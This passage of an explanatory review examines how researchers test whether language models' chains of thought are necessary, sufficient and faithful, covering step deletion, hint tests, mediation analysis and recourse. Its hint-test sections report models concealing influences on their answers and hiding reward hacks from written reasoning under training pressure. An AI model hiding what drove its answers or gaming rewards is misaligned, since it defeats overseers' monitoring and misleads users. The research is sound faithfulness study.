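The researchers also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 chains from which they had removed half the steps. Their table shows that the length of its reasoning on MATH fell by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens (words or parts of words), while accuracy stayed at 88%. They report the cut as 66%, but that is roughly the share that remained. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, length fell from 349 to 279 tokens and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

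### Reaching the correct answer is a different goal

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also shorten chains, and they call their measures PS and PN. But both measures concern the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model gave:

- PS is the chance that inserting the chain would turn an incorrect answer into the correct one.
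- PN is the chance that the model would no longer reach the correct answer if an incorrect version replaced one step and the model rewrote the rest.

In practice, the method uses a simplified PS, which is 1 if the chain leads to the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. If PS is 1, the method tests each step by replacing it and generating several new continuations that avoid the original content. Another model judges whether each new chain is valid, and the step's score is 1 minus the average judgement. If 8 of 10 new chains are valid, the step scores 0.2, and the method drops it if the threshold is above 0.2.

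One version of this method cut the average chain on GSM8K from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On the much harder AIME problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The method doesn't shorten chains that reach a wrong answer, and only 16.7% of the original AIME chains reached the right one, so the small drop doesn't show that models need nearly every step for hard problems.

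A chain can be faithful and still get a PS of 0. If a model writes "15 × 12 = 170" and answers 170 because of that step, the chain explains the mistake. A useful step can also get a low PN because the model could have solved the problem another way. Pruning by correctness makes sense for finding a short solution, but an auditor who wants to explain an output should compare each new answer with the model's original answer, even if that answer was wrong.

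Zhao and colleagues add that Yu and colleagues always leave the earlier steps unchanged when they test a step. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this test measures only the necessity part, so it could miss a step like the check in the pens example.

### Testing internal features shared by the chain and the answer

Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran each question once with a chain of thought and once without, and identified the features that were active in both runs when the model gave its answer.

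For the necessity test, they removed the shared features from the run without a chain and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For the sufficiency test, they set all the activity at that point to zero, restored only the shared features, and measured how much of the probability returned:

Recovery = (P with shared features restored − P with everything at zero) / (original P − P with everything at zero)

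A recovery of 1 means that the shared features fully restored the answer's original probability. These are some of the results on LogiQA:

| Model | Fall in probability without shared features | Recovery with shared features only | Recovery with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 | 1.147 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.356 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.145 | 1.018 | 0.919 |

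Qwen's shared features were both important and enough to restore the answer, while random features restored almost nothing. Llama's shared features also restored the answer, but so did random ones. The random features came from all those active in the run without a chain. In Llama, about three quarters of these were shared, so the two sets overlapped heavily and we can learn little about the shared features in particular from Llama's high recovery.

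These tests don't identify which written steps mattered. They cover only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. Features that represent the chosen answer could be active in both runs, however the model reached that answer. Wang and colleagues excluded features for the answer letters, such as "B", and their necessity results hardly changed, but features for the content of the chosen option could remain. Wang and colleagues also found important features active in both runs that the chain never mentioned.

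On Llama-3.1-8B, this necessity measure had a rank correlation of only about 0.10 with Lanham's tests and 0.25 with the unlearning test. Wang and colleagues expected this, because different tests change the written text, the knowledge stored in the model, or its activity during one run. A low score on one test is therefore a poor predictor of the result on another.

### Removing the evidence that a step quotes

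Testers usually can't edit the internal activity of commercial chatbots, but they can ask a model to connect each step of its reasoning to the question. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Each model wrote up to five steps and supported each with an exact quote from the question. The researchers then replaced one quote at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again.

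The answer changed in only 10% to 12% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign that most steps did not drive the answer. But they removed evidence from the question, not steps from the chain, and the questions often repeated their evidence. One question described a baby with "recurrent bacterial infections". After the researchers removed that phrase, the question still mentioned repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections and the baby's silver hair, a strong clue to the diagnosis. This necessity test is likely to miss evidence when the question contains other evidence for the same answer.

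Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, based on two rates with very different denominators. For ChatGPT-5, removing steps made the answer wrong in an average of 5% of tests on questions the model had answered correctly, and made it right in 31% of tests on questions it had got wrong. But the model had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so the harm was equivalent to losing about 4.6 correct answers (5% of 92) and the benefit to gaining about 2.5 (31% of 8).

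Accuracy fell for all three models, as this calculation suggests. Claude's fell by 1 percentage point according to the paper's text and by 8 according to its table, but only the larger figure fits the rates. Some of the changes, in either direction, may have been noise, since the researchers report no reruns of the unedited questions.

### Is an unneeded chain unfaithful?

Most of these studies found chains or steps that models did not seem to need. Researchers disagree about whether that makes them unfaithful.

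The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, by nostalgebraist, argues that many tests measure the wrong property by checking whether the answer depends only on the chain. A chain can be accurate without meeting that condition. For example, a model may work out an easy answer before it writes anything, then describe the same reasoning in its chain. Removing this accurate chain would not change the answer. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the answer could depend on a code hidden in the chain's wording.

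Adding mistakes to a chain of thought creates a further problem. nostalgebraist imagines a person who loses control of their voice, hears themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and regains control just in time to name the main language of Paris. If they say "French", they contradict what they were made to say, and the test would count this as unfaithful. To pass, they would have to say something they know to be false. On this view, larger models may fail more often simply because they recognise more mistakes.

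Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful, but they see no strong reason to believe that it is. A step that the model needs to solve a problem has to contain something useful, whereas any plausible sentence could replace an unneeded step without changing the answer.

Zhao and colleagues worry most about people who read chains of thought to catch dangerous behaviour, since some of the steps may have had no effect. nostalgebraist replies that the same difficulty arises with other ways of studying models. When backup parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have switched off, nobody concludes that the original part was deceptive.

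Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear which claim is being tested. "The model needed to write this down" is a claim about necessity, and it is false if the model reaches the same answer without the chain. "The model chose this answer because of these facts" is a different claim, and removing the chain hardly tests it. A better test is to change those facts in the question or, with access to the parameters, make the model forget them. A failed necessity test doesn't even show that the written steps went unused, because the model may have used them while also being able to answer directly (another case of redundant causes).

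For monitoring, however, necessity matters a great deal. If a model can't complete a harmful task without writing out its plan, a reader has a good chance of seeing the plan. A harmless-looking chain is much less reassuring when the model can complete the task without one, even if most of its chains are accurate.

A tester should ask the model each question without a chain of thought before testing any steps. If the answer stays the same, the written chain as a whole was unnecessary, and low scores for its steps add little information. If the answer changes reliably, the chain made a difference, and the steps are worth testing to find out which were responsible.

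### When an edit changes how the model works

An edit can also make a model stop using a step it would normally use. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, which added pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. To add 111 and 435, for example, it wrote "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed the second step to begin "611 + 30". A model that relied on the text would write 641 next, while one with another source for the sum might still write 541.

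Across five kinds of step, the model gave the altered result 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it just had to copy the final sum from the previous sentence, it copied an altered sum only about half the time, so it evidently had another way to get the answer.

Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after each edit and classified 60 of the results by hand:

| What the model did next | Share |
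|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Ignored the faulty working and gave the correct answer | 13.3% |
| Added an odd extra step to get back to the correct answer | 10.0% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

A test that checks only whether the final answer changes would count the step as unnecessary in each of the first three rows. But a model that stops to correct an error has clearly read the step, and it may well have relied on the original, correct version.

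To look for such a switch, Kang and colleagues made the same change to the model's internal activity at different layers. Changes in the middle layers usually produced the altered result, while earlier and later changes usually left the original result. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect the error and the model then uses another source. A change in the middle layers would come too late for the model to switch, but early enough to affect the result.

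Another possible explanation is that copying activity into a middle layer is a stronger intervention than changing a digit in the text, because that activity already contains the results of earlier processing. The experiment doesn't prove that the model would have used the step if nobody had edited it.

The model that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested, by contrast, usually followed edits to the text of its steps. Its task was to look up made-up facts, so it had no prior knowledge to show that an altered fact was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B could do the sums itself and detect a wrong one. Tests of whether a model uses its written steps can avoid much of this problem by using invented facts, so that an edited step looks as believable as the original.

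## Checking for influences the chain of thought does not mention

A chain of thought can pass every test of its steps and still omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose a user asks a model which enzyme a drug blocks and adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes three sentences about the drug's structure and answers B. Editing those sentences may show that the model used them, but no edit to the chain can show that the model would have answered C without the mention of the professor.

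The hint test looks for omissions of this kind by planting an influence and checking whether the chain reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, runs it in four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain from the second run acknowledges the hint.

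If a hint changes a model's answers on 30 of 100 questions and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 12 of those cases, the model scores 12/30, or 40%. The score excludes the 70 questions where the hint didn't change the answer.

### What the test establishes

The first three steps test whether the hint was necessary. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so if the model gives another answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it, the hint was necessary for the switch. If the model's answers are repeatable, the share of all questions on which it switches (30% here) is also the hint's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

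The fourth step checks whether the chain mentions the hint, not whether the reasons in the chain are necessary or sufficient for the answer. The tester never removes a stated reason to see whether the answer changes. The tester also doesn't keep the stated reasons when removing the hint, because the model writes a new chain for the unhinted prompt. A chain that credits both the professor and the drug's structure therefore passes even if the structure played no part, while one that cites only the structure fails even if the structure mattered a great deal.

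The test also misses hints that agree with the model's own answer. If the model would have chosen B anyway, adding the professor's opinion doesn't change the answer, and the tester drops the case. But the model may have used the opinion in place of reasoning about the drug, which would make the opinion another cause with a backup.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These features changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but their chains of thought did not mention them.

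In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it, so a long chain is not necessarily complete. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

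*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental training run on reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In that run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, which suggests that pressure on the written reasoning caused the omissions.

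Young's own tests, from early 2026, cover 12 reasoning models with public parameters. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of this rate. QwQ scored 56.3% and OLMo-3.1 scored 81.0%, though both have 32 billion parameters.

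The kind of hint mattered too. Young scored every switch in two ways, one stricter than the other:

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the prompt lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
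| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young suggests that models may be more likely to discuss rule-breaking than deference to an expert because their training encourages them to flag rule-breaking, whereas admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently.

Noise could explain part of the low figure in the first row. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs, so the reminder of an earlier answer switched only about 11% of them. If 3% of runs would have switched to the hinted option anyway, more than a quarter of those switches would have happened without the hint, and the chain of thought would have had no influence to mention. Young set the temperature to 0, which reduces this problem, but ran each unhinted question only once, so the tests can't measure how large the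 effect of noise was.

A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, switched only 186 answers, or about 3% of runs. Ordinary variation could account for many of those.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint?

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two judges may have applied different standards. The last of these can make a large difference, as Young (2026) shows in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* by scoring the same 10,276 switches with three methods:

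- A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, followed by a panel of three language models for chains with no matching phrase, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The professor hint caused the most disagreement. In 883 cases, the search and panel counted an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in only 2. The model might mention the professor's view, work through the chemistry and settle on B "for these reasons", without stating that its answer depends on the hint.

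The choice of judge also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young therefore recommends reporting a range from several judges. The switch in the answer has already established that it depended on the hint, which no judge could establish from the chain alone. The judge decides only whether the chain mentions that dependence.

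A tester also has to decide which text to search, because reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a final answer for the user. Using a rough keyword search, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer is often just a brief summary, written without any instruction to include every influence. A user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

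### Do chains that omit the hint pass other tests?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. A chain compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. They argue that a missing mention is not enough to prove a chain unfaithful, but they don't claim that all chains are faithful.

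They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models answered questions from three datasets with one of three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, when a model switched its answer, the hint test labelled its chain of thought unfaithful about 80% of the time or more. With the metadata and the squares, it did so nearly every time.

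They then ran the filler and unlearning tests from the previous section on the chains that had failed. A chain passed the filler test if replacing it with dots changed the answer, and the unlearning test if making the model forget the knowledge behind any one step did. These are the pass rates when we pool their counts across datasets and hints:

| Model | Chains that failed the hint test | Passed the filler test | Passed the unlearning test |
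|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 24% of 4,570 | 26% of 3,155 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 41% of 745 | 76% of 400 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 48% of 273 | 77% of 122 |

The denominators differ because some chains were unsuitable for a test. Llama-3-8B often wrote an empty or broken chain after reading a hint, so its rates cover a small minority of its cases.

A chain can also pass at least one of the tests fairly easily, because they mostly cover different chains. A chain passes the filler test when the answer changes without it, but qualifies for the unlearning test only when the answer stays the same. For Llama-3.2-3B, up to 81% of the chains that failed the hint test could have passed one of these two tests. Passing shows that the chain, or the knowledge in it, affected the answer, but not that a reader could learn from the chain why the model chose B.

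The results for larger models depended heavily on the hint. With black squares, 72% of Qwen-3-32B's failed chains on one dataset passed the filler test. With the metadata hint, only 1 of Llama-3.3-70B's 659 failed chains passed. The metadata contains the explicit answer, so the model had little need for a chain.

### Sampling more chains

If a chain leaves out the hint only because it is a short summary, another chain for the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains per question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. They then calculated **faithful@k**, the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint:

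faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of chains that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. The result is averaged over questions.

For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 with 16 chains, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. The curves for the metadata and the black squares hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor is incompleteness, but that the failure to mention the metadata and the black squares looks more like real unfaithfulness.

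Under this formula, a steep curve and a nearly flat one can come from the same process with different base rates. If 100 chains switch and 10 of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84. If only 1 mentions it, the figures are 0.01 and 0.16. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the score can't show, for any one question, whether the hint shaped every chain or whether a few chains happened to be faithful. They argue that the contrast between hints favours the first explanation, but a very low rate of mentions would also produce a flat curve.

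The judge, a language model called gpt-oss-20b, adds to the uncertainty. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 100 chains. It agreed with them on 80, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. Those percentages imply that 16 chains credited the hint, and that the judge found 5 of them and wrongly added 9 others. The errors barely change the overall rate, since the judge would label 86 chains unfaithful and the researchers 84. But they matter for faithful@k, where one false acknowledgement in a set of 16 chains counts as a success. If many of the judge's errors came from chains that named the professor without crediting the advice, they would have steepened the curve that rose most.

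Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains of thought that contained no hint-related words, and their conclusions held, so the judge's errors are a smaller problem for those two tests.

Sampling 16 chains of thought can help an auditor discover that a hint matters, but most users will see only one chain, so faithful@1 is the relevant measure for them.

### How much of the hint's effect passes through the chain?

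A hint in the prompt can affect the answer indirectly, by changing the chain of thought, or directly, even if the chain of thought stays the same. **Causal mediation analysis** separates these effects by pairing the prompt from one run with the chain of thought from another.

The tester needs a plain prompt, a hinted prompt, and the chain that the model wrote for each. Call these the plain chain and the hinted chain. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

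- **Natural direct effect (NDE)** = P(hinted prompt, plain chain) − P(plain prompt, plain chain)
- **Natural indirect effect (NIE)** = P(plain prompt, hinted chain) − P(plain prompt, plain chain)

To measure the direct effect, researchers keep the hint but give the model the chain of thought it wrote without the hint. This isolates the influence that bypasses the chain. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the chain the model wrote with it. This is a sufficiency test because it measures whether the chain alone can carry the hint's effect.

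These invented probabilities show two ways the results might come out:

| Prompt | Chain | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hinted | Plain | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Plain | Hinted | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Hinted | Hinted | 0.90 | 0.92 |

For Model 1, the direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10, or 0.25, and the indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.10, or 0.50. The total effect of the hint is 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.80. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.75, less than the total, because the hint and the hinted chain have slightly more effect together than separately.

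For Model 2, the direct effect is 0.78 and the indirect effect is 0.75, but the total is only 0.82. Either route alone produces nearly the whole effect, just as either the threat or the slur alone is enough to trigger the OR filter.

A tester can also use the same four numbers to check whether the hinted chain is necessary, by keeping the hint, replacing the hinted chain with the plain one, and comparing the last row with the second. Model 1's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, while Model 2's falls only from 0.92 to 0.88. Model 2's hinted chain could produce nearly the whole effect without the hint, but it was hardly necessary when the hint was present. A tester who reports only the NIE would miss this difference.

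Zaman and Srivastava calculated both effects for chains that did not mention the hint. The indirect effect was reliably above zero with the professor hint for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. The chains also worked by making other options less likely, so a chain may help the hinted answer by leaving out the argument that would have supported the original answer.

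The larger models mostly showed the same pattern. The one odd exception was Qwen-3-32B, which had a negative indirect effect with the metadata hint, meaning that the chains of thought it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was removed.

These results are evidence against the idea that chains are only written after the fact and have no effect on the answer. They are weaker evidence that the chains give the real reasons for the answer. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the model then reads that argument and answers B, the indirect effect will be large, but someone who reads the chain will think the chemistry determined the answer. Some chains also state their answer, and a chain containing "so the answer is B" could raise the probability of B even if the reasoning had no effect. A tester should cut such statements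 before moving a chain to another prompt.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete or unfaithful. It is incomplete if the drug's structure contributed to the answer and the professor's opinion settled it, but the chain mentions only the structure. It is unfaithful if the professor's opinion alone decided the answer and the model came up with a justification based on the structure.

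Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that the model may follow several lines of reasoning at once, with the chain describing one that doesn't involve the hint. They can't distinguish this from ordinary incompleteness. But the model answered C when it was given the same question about the same drug without the hint. Whatever the other line of reasoning was, the facts in the question were not enough to produce B on their own. A reader who trusts the incomplete chain will still wrongly predict that the model would answer B if nobody mentioned a professor.

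To tell the readings apart, a tester has to test the reasons that the chain does give. One way is to keep the hint but change the drug's structure in the question so that it no longer supports B. If the model becomes less likely to answer B, the structure contributed to the answer and the chain was incomplete. If the model still answers B every time, the structure fails both the sufficiency and necessity tests, because the model did not answer B when it had the original structure without the hint, and it still answers B when the structure no longer supports it.

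A strong hint could hide a real contribution from the structure, though, if the hint alone is enough to produce B. The tester can check this by weakening the hint, for example by attributing the opinion to a classmate, and then changing the structure again.

Another way to check is to change the hint so that it favors a different option. Suppose the model switches to D when the professor prefers D. If its chain now cites the same feature of the drug as evidence for D, the model is fitting its stated reasons to the answer. If the chain still treats that feature as evidence for B but gives more weight to something else, it probably describes part of the model's actual reasoning.

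Evidence from inside the model may eventually help too. Zaman and Srivastava examined chains with no hint-related words using the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words. Hint-related words still appeared in the internal activity, often near "however" or at the start of a numbered step. This suggests that the hint was active while the model wrote, but not that it affected the text at those points.

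Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, present VERITAS, a method that describes in words how the model's computation develops from layer to layer as it writes each part of the chain. They train a classifier on features of these descriptions to detect how and where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The classifier could help separate the two readings only if its training examples distinguish them. If every omitted hint were labelled unfaithful, the classifier would learn to confuse the two readings as well.

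## Combining the two results into a verdict

Running both tests on a stated reason has four possible outcomes, and each calls for a different follow-up:

| Necessary? | Sufficient? | What this suggests | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The factor decided the output in this context | Repeat the sufficiency test with replacements from a different set of inputs, and check whether part of the factor would do |
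| Yes | No | The factor needs a partner | Keep it together with other factors, one at a time, until the original output returns |
| No | Yes | The factor has a backup | Remove it along with the suspected backups, then restore them one at a time |
| No | No | The factor is irrelevant, or it has both a backup and a partner | Remove and keep whole groups of factors, and compare the results with random groups of the same size |

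The same row can support one explanation and refute another. The threat in the OR filter belongs in the third row because it was enough to trigger the flag, but removing it would not have let the message through.

An explanation can also pass both tests without being informative. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on explaining networks that process graphs, points out that citing the complete input earns the maximum score when a tester removes what the explanation cites. The complete input is also sufficient, because keeping all of it leaves the network's output unchanged. A tester should therefore report how much of the input an explanation cites.

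### What a single score hides

Averaging the two results is the simplest way to merge them, but very different pairs can have the same average. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) instead uses a weighted harmonic mean, which it calls the characterization score. With equal weights, the formula is 2 × N × S / (N + S), where N is necessity and S is sufficiency, both scaled so that higher is better.

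| Necessity | Sufficiency | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The harmonic mean penalises a large gap between the sufficiency and necessity scores, but it can't distinguish a factor that needs a partner from one that has a backup. It also gives the threat in the OR filter a score of 0, as if the threat had nothing to do with the flag. The True-Thinking Score for steps in a chain of thought is an average, so it also hides whether a step needs a partner or has a backup.

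Separate pass rates also leave out how many explanations pass both tests. Suppose 70 of 100 explanations pass the necessity test and 70 pass the sufficiency test. If the same 30 explanations fail both, 70 pass both. If no explanation fails both, 60 fail one test or the other and 40 pass both. The joint rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Tian and Pearl could often give only bounds for the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for a similar reason. A tester who has run both tests on every explanation can count how many pass both.

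### Searching for a set that does well on both tests

Researchers can also combine the two criteria earlier, when they choose which features to cite. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam search for a small set of features that minimises a weighted total:

Total = α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap)

The two gaps come from the paper's definitions of sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency gap is how far the average output is from the original when only the set is kept, and the necessity gap is how far it is from the model's baseline when only the set is replaced. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on sufficiency.

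A low total limits the size of both gaps. Because neither gap can be negative, neither weighted gap can exceed the total. If the total is e, the sufficiency gap is therefore at most e/α and the necessity gap is at most e/(1 − α). With a total of 0.05 and α at 0.5, both gaps are at most 0.10. With α at 0.8, the sufficiency gap is at most 0.0625, but the necessity gap could be as large as 0.25. These limits are of little use when the total is high. If the output is a probability, a total of 0.5 with equal weights allows either gap to be as large as 1 if the other is 0.

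Bharti and colleagues also prove that sufficient and necessary sets usually overlap. If they shared no features, removing the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place. The output would then have to be close to the baseline, because the necessary set is gone, and close to the original, because the sufficient set remains. It can't be both if the original and the baseline are far enough apart. The proof requires one of the two sets to keep its property when other features are added. This isn't always true, as we saw with the review "never dull and a joy".

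Their experiments show how much the choice of α matters. They trained a model to use 10 facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. When they limited explanations to three facts, the best three kept changing as α rose. An explanation's meaning therefore depends partly on the weight α, so a tester should report its value.

They also explained a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, because one area could be enough for the classifier. The necessary sets included at least part of every area. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might think the classifier had missed the rest. The standard explanation methods they tested often found sufficient sets but not necessary ones, though their own method had an advantage because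 it optimised directly for the scores.

The results for a smile detector are harder to interpret. The smile alone was sufficient but not necessary, and the necessary set also included dimples and eyes. To test necessity, the researchers removed part of the face and had a generator fill it in based on the rest. When they removed the smile, the generator usually drew another one because the remaining features suggested it. The test therefore usually restored the feature it was meant to remove, so its result reflects how smiles correlate with other features in real faces as well as how the classifier works.

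### Sufficiency as precision and necessity as recall

Watson and colleagues define the two measures across a whole set of inputs. Their sufficiency score, which statisticians call precision, is the share of inputs with the factor that also get the output. Their necessity score, or recall, is the share of inputs with the output that also have the factor.

Suppose the lender's model refuses 200 of 1,000 applications. Of the refused applicants, 150 have both a low income and high debts, and the other 50 have a recent bankruptcy but not a low income. Another 150 applicants have a low income without high debts, and the model accepts them.

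| Factor | Applications with it | Refused | Sufficiency (precision) | Necessity (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 300 | 150 | 50% | 75% |
| Low income and high debts | 150 | 150 | 100% | 75% |
| Bankruptcy | 50 | 50 | 100% | 25% |

Bankruptcy has low recall because most refusals happen for another reason. But each of the 50 bankrupt applicants would have been accepted without the bankruptcy, so it would pass an ordinary necessity test for any of them. Recall measures how much of the model's behaviour a reason covers, so it is a poor guide to what would help one applicant.

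Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), uses both measures:

1. Choose an output, a collection of inputs and a threshold for sufficiency, such as 90%.
2. List the candidate factors and their combinations, with the preferred ones first. Simpler combinations usually come before longer ones.
3. Keep each candidate that meets the threshold, unless a preferred version of it is already on the list.
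4. Calculate what share of the cases with that output the whole list covers.

For the lender, LENS would return "bankruptcy" and "low income and high debts", which together cover all 200 refusals. Raising the threshold tends to exclude factors and reduce coverage, while lowering it adds less reliable factors. This output is more useful than a merged score when a decision has several possible causes, because it keeps them separate and shows whether the list is complete.

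In one experiment, a classifier wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for that label. Replacing any one of them with "plate" made the label negative, so each was also necessary.

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors, a method that looks for a single sufficient rule. On 100 credit applications with a 90% threshold, Anchors' rules missed the threshold 14% of the time, while LENS always met it. LENS also found more sufficient sets than SHAP's top-ranked features at every size from one to nine. But LENS checks every combination, so it works only when a tester can reduce the input to a few parts. For emails, the researchers used parts such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence.

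SHAP's Shapley values average a feature's gains in sufficiency across groups of other features, which hides the difference that LENS preserves. In the OR filter, adding the threat to an empty message raises sufficiency from 0 to 1, but adding it to a message with the slur leaves sufficiency at 1. The average gain is 0.5. In the AND filter, adding the insult to an empty message leaves sufficiency at 0, but adding it to a message with the identity term raises sufficiency from 0 to 1. The average gain is again 0.5, even though the slur can replace the threat in the first filter, while the insult needs the identity term in the second.

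### Telling someone what to change

Shanklin and colleagues argue that testers must justify a measure of faithfulness by the setting in which people will use the explanation. They divide each measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine those responses. Their case study is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the principal reasons. They examine a bank's proposed method for selecting those reasons, based on a form of Shapley value, and conclude that the law and the purpose of the notices support some of its choices but leave others open.

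If an explanation is meant to tell someone what to change, the tester needs to run a necessity test on everything it cites, taken together. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how a true reason can fail this test. A family applying for public housing in the US has assets above the limit and a home it could live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explains that the family's assets are too high. The family could reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again because of the home.

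Arunkumar V calls an explanation **recourse-valid** if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. It follows from the rule about hitting sets that a single reason meets this standard only if it shares a fact with every other sufficient reason. In six of the seven rule systems in the study, no single reason met this standard in at least 95% of refusals that had several reasons.

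Checking whether the stated reasons were true did little to separate good explanations from bad ones. Arunkumar V measured this with AUROC, the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the explanation named a rule that had applied scored 0.49. The language model GPT-6 Luna scored 0.62 when it judged whether the reasons were correct, but 0.97 when it judged whether acting on them would work.

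The strongest commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%.

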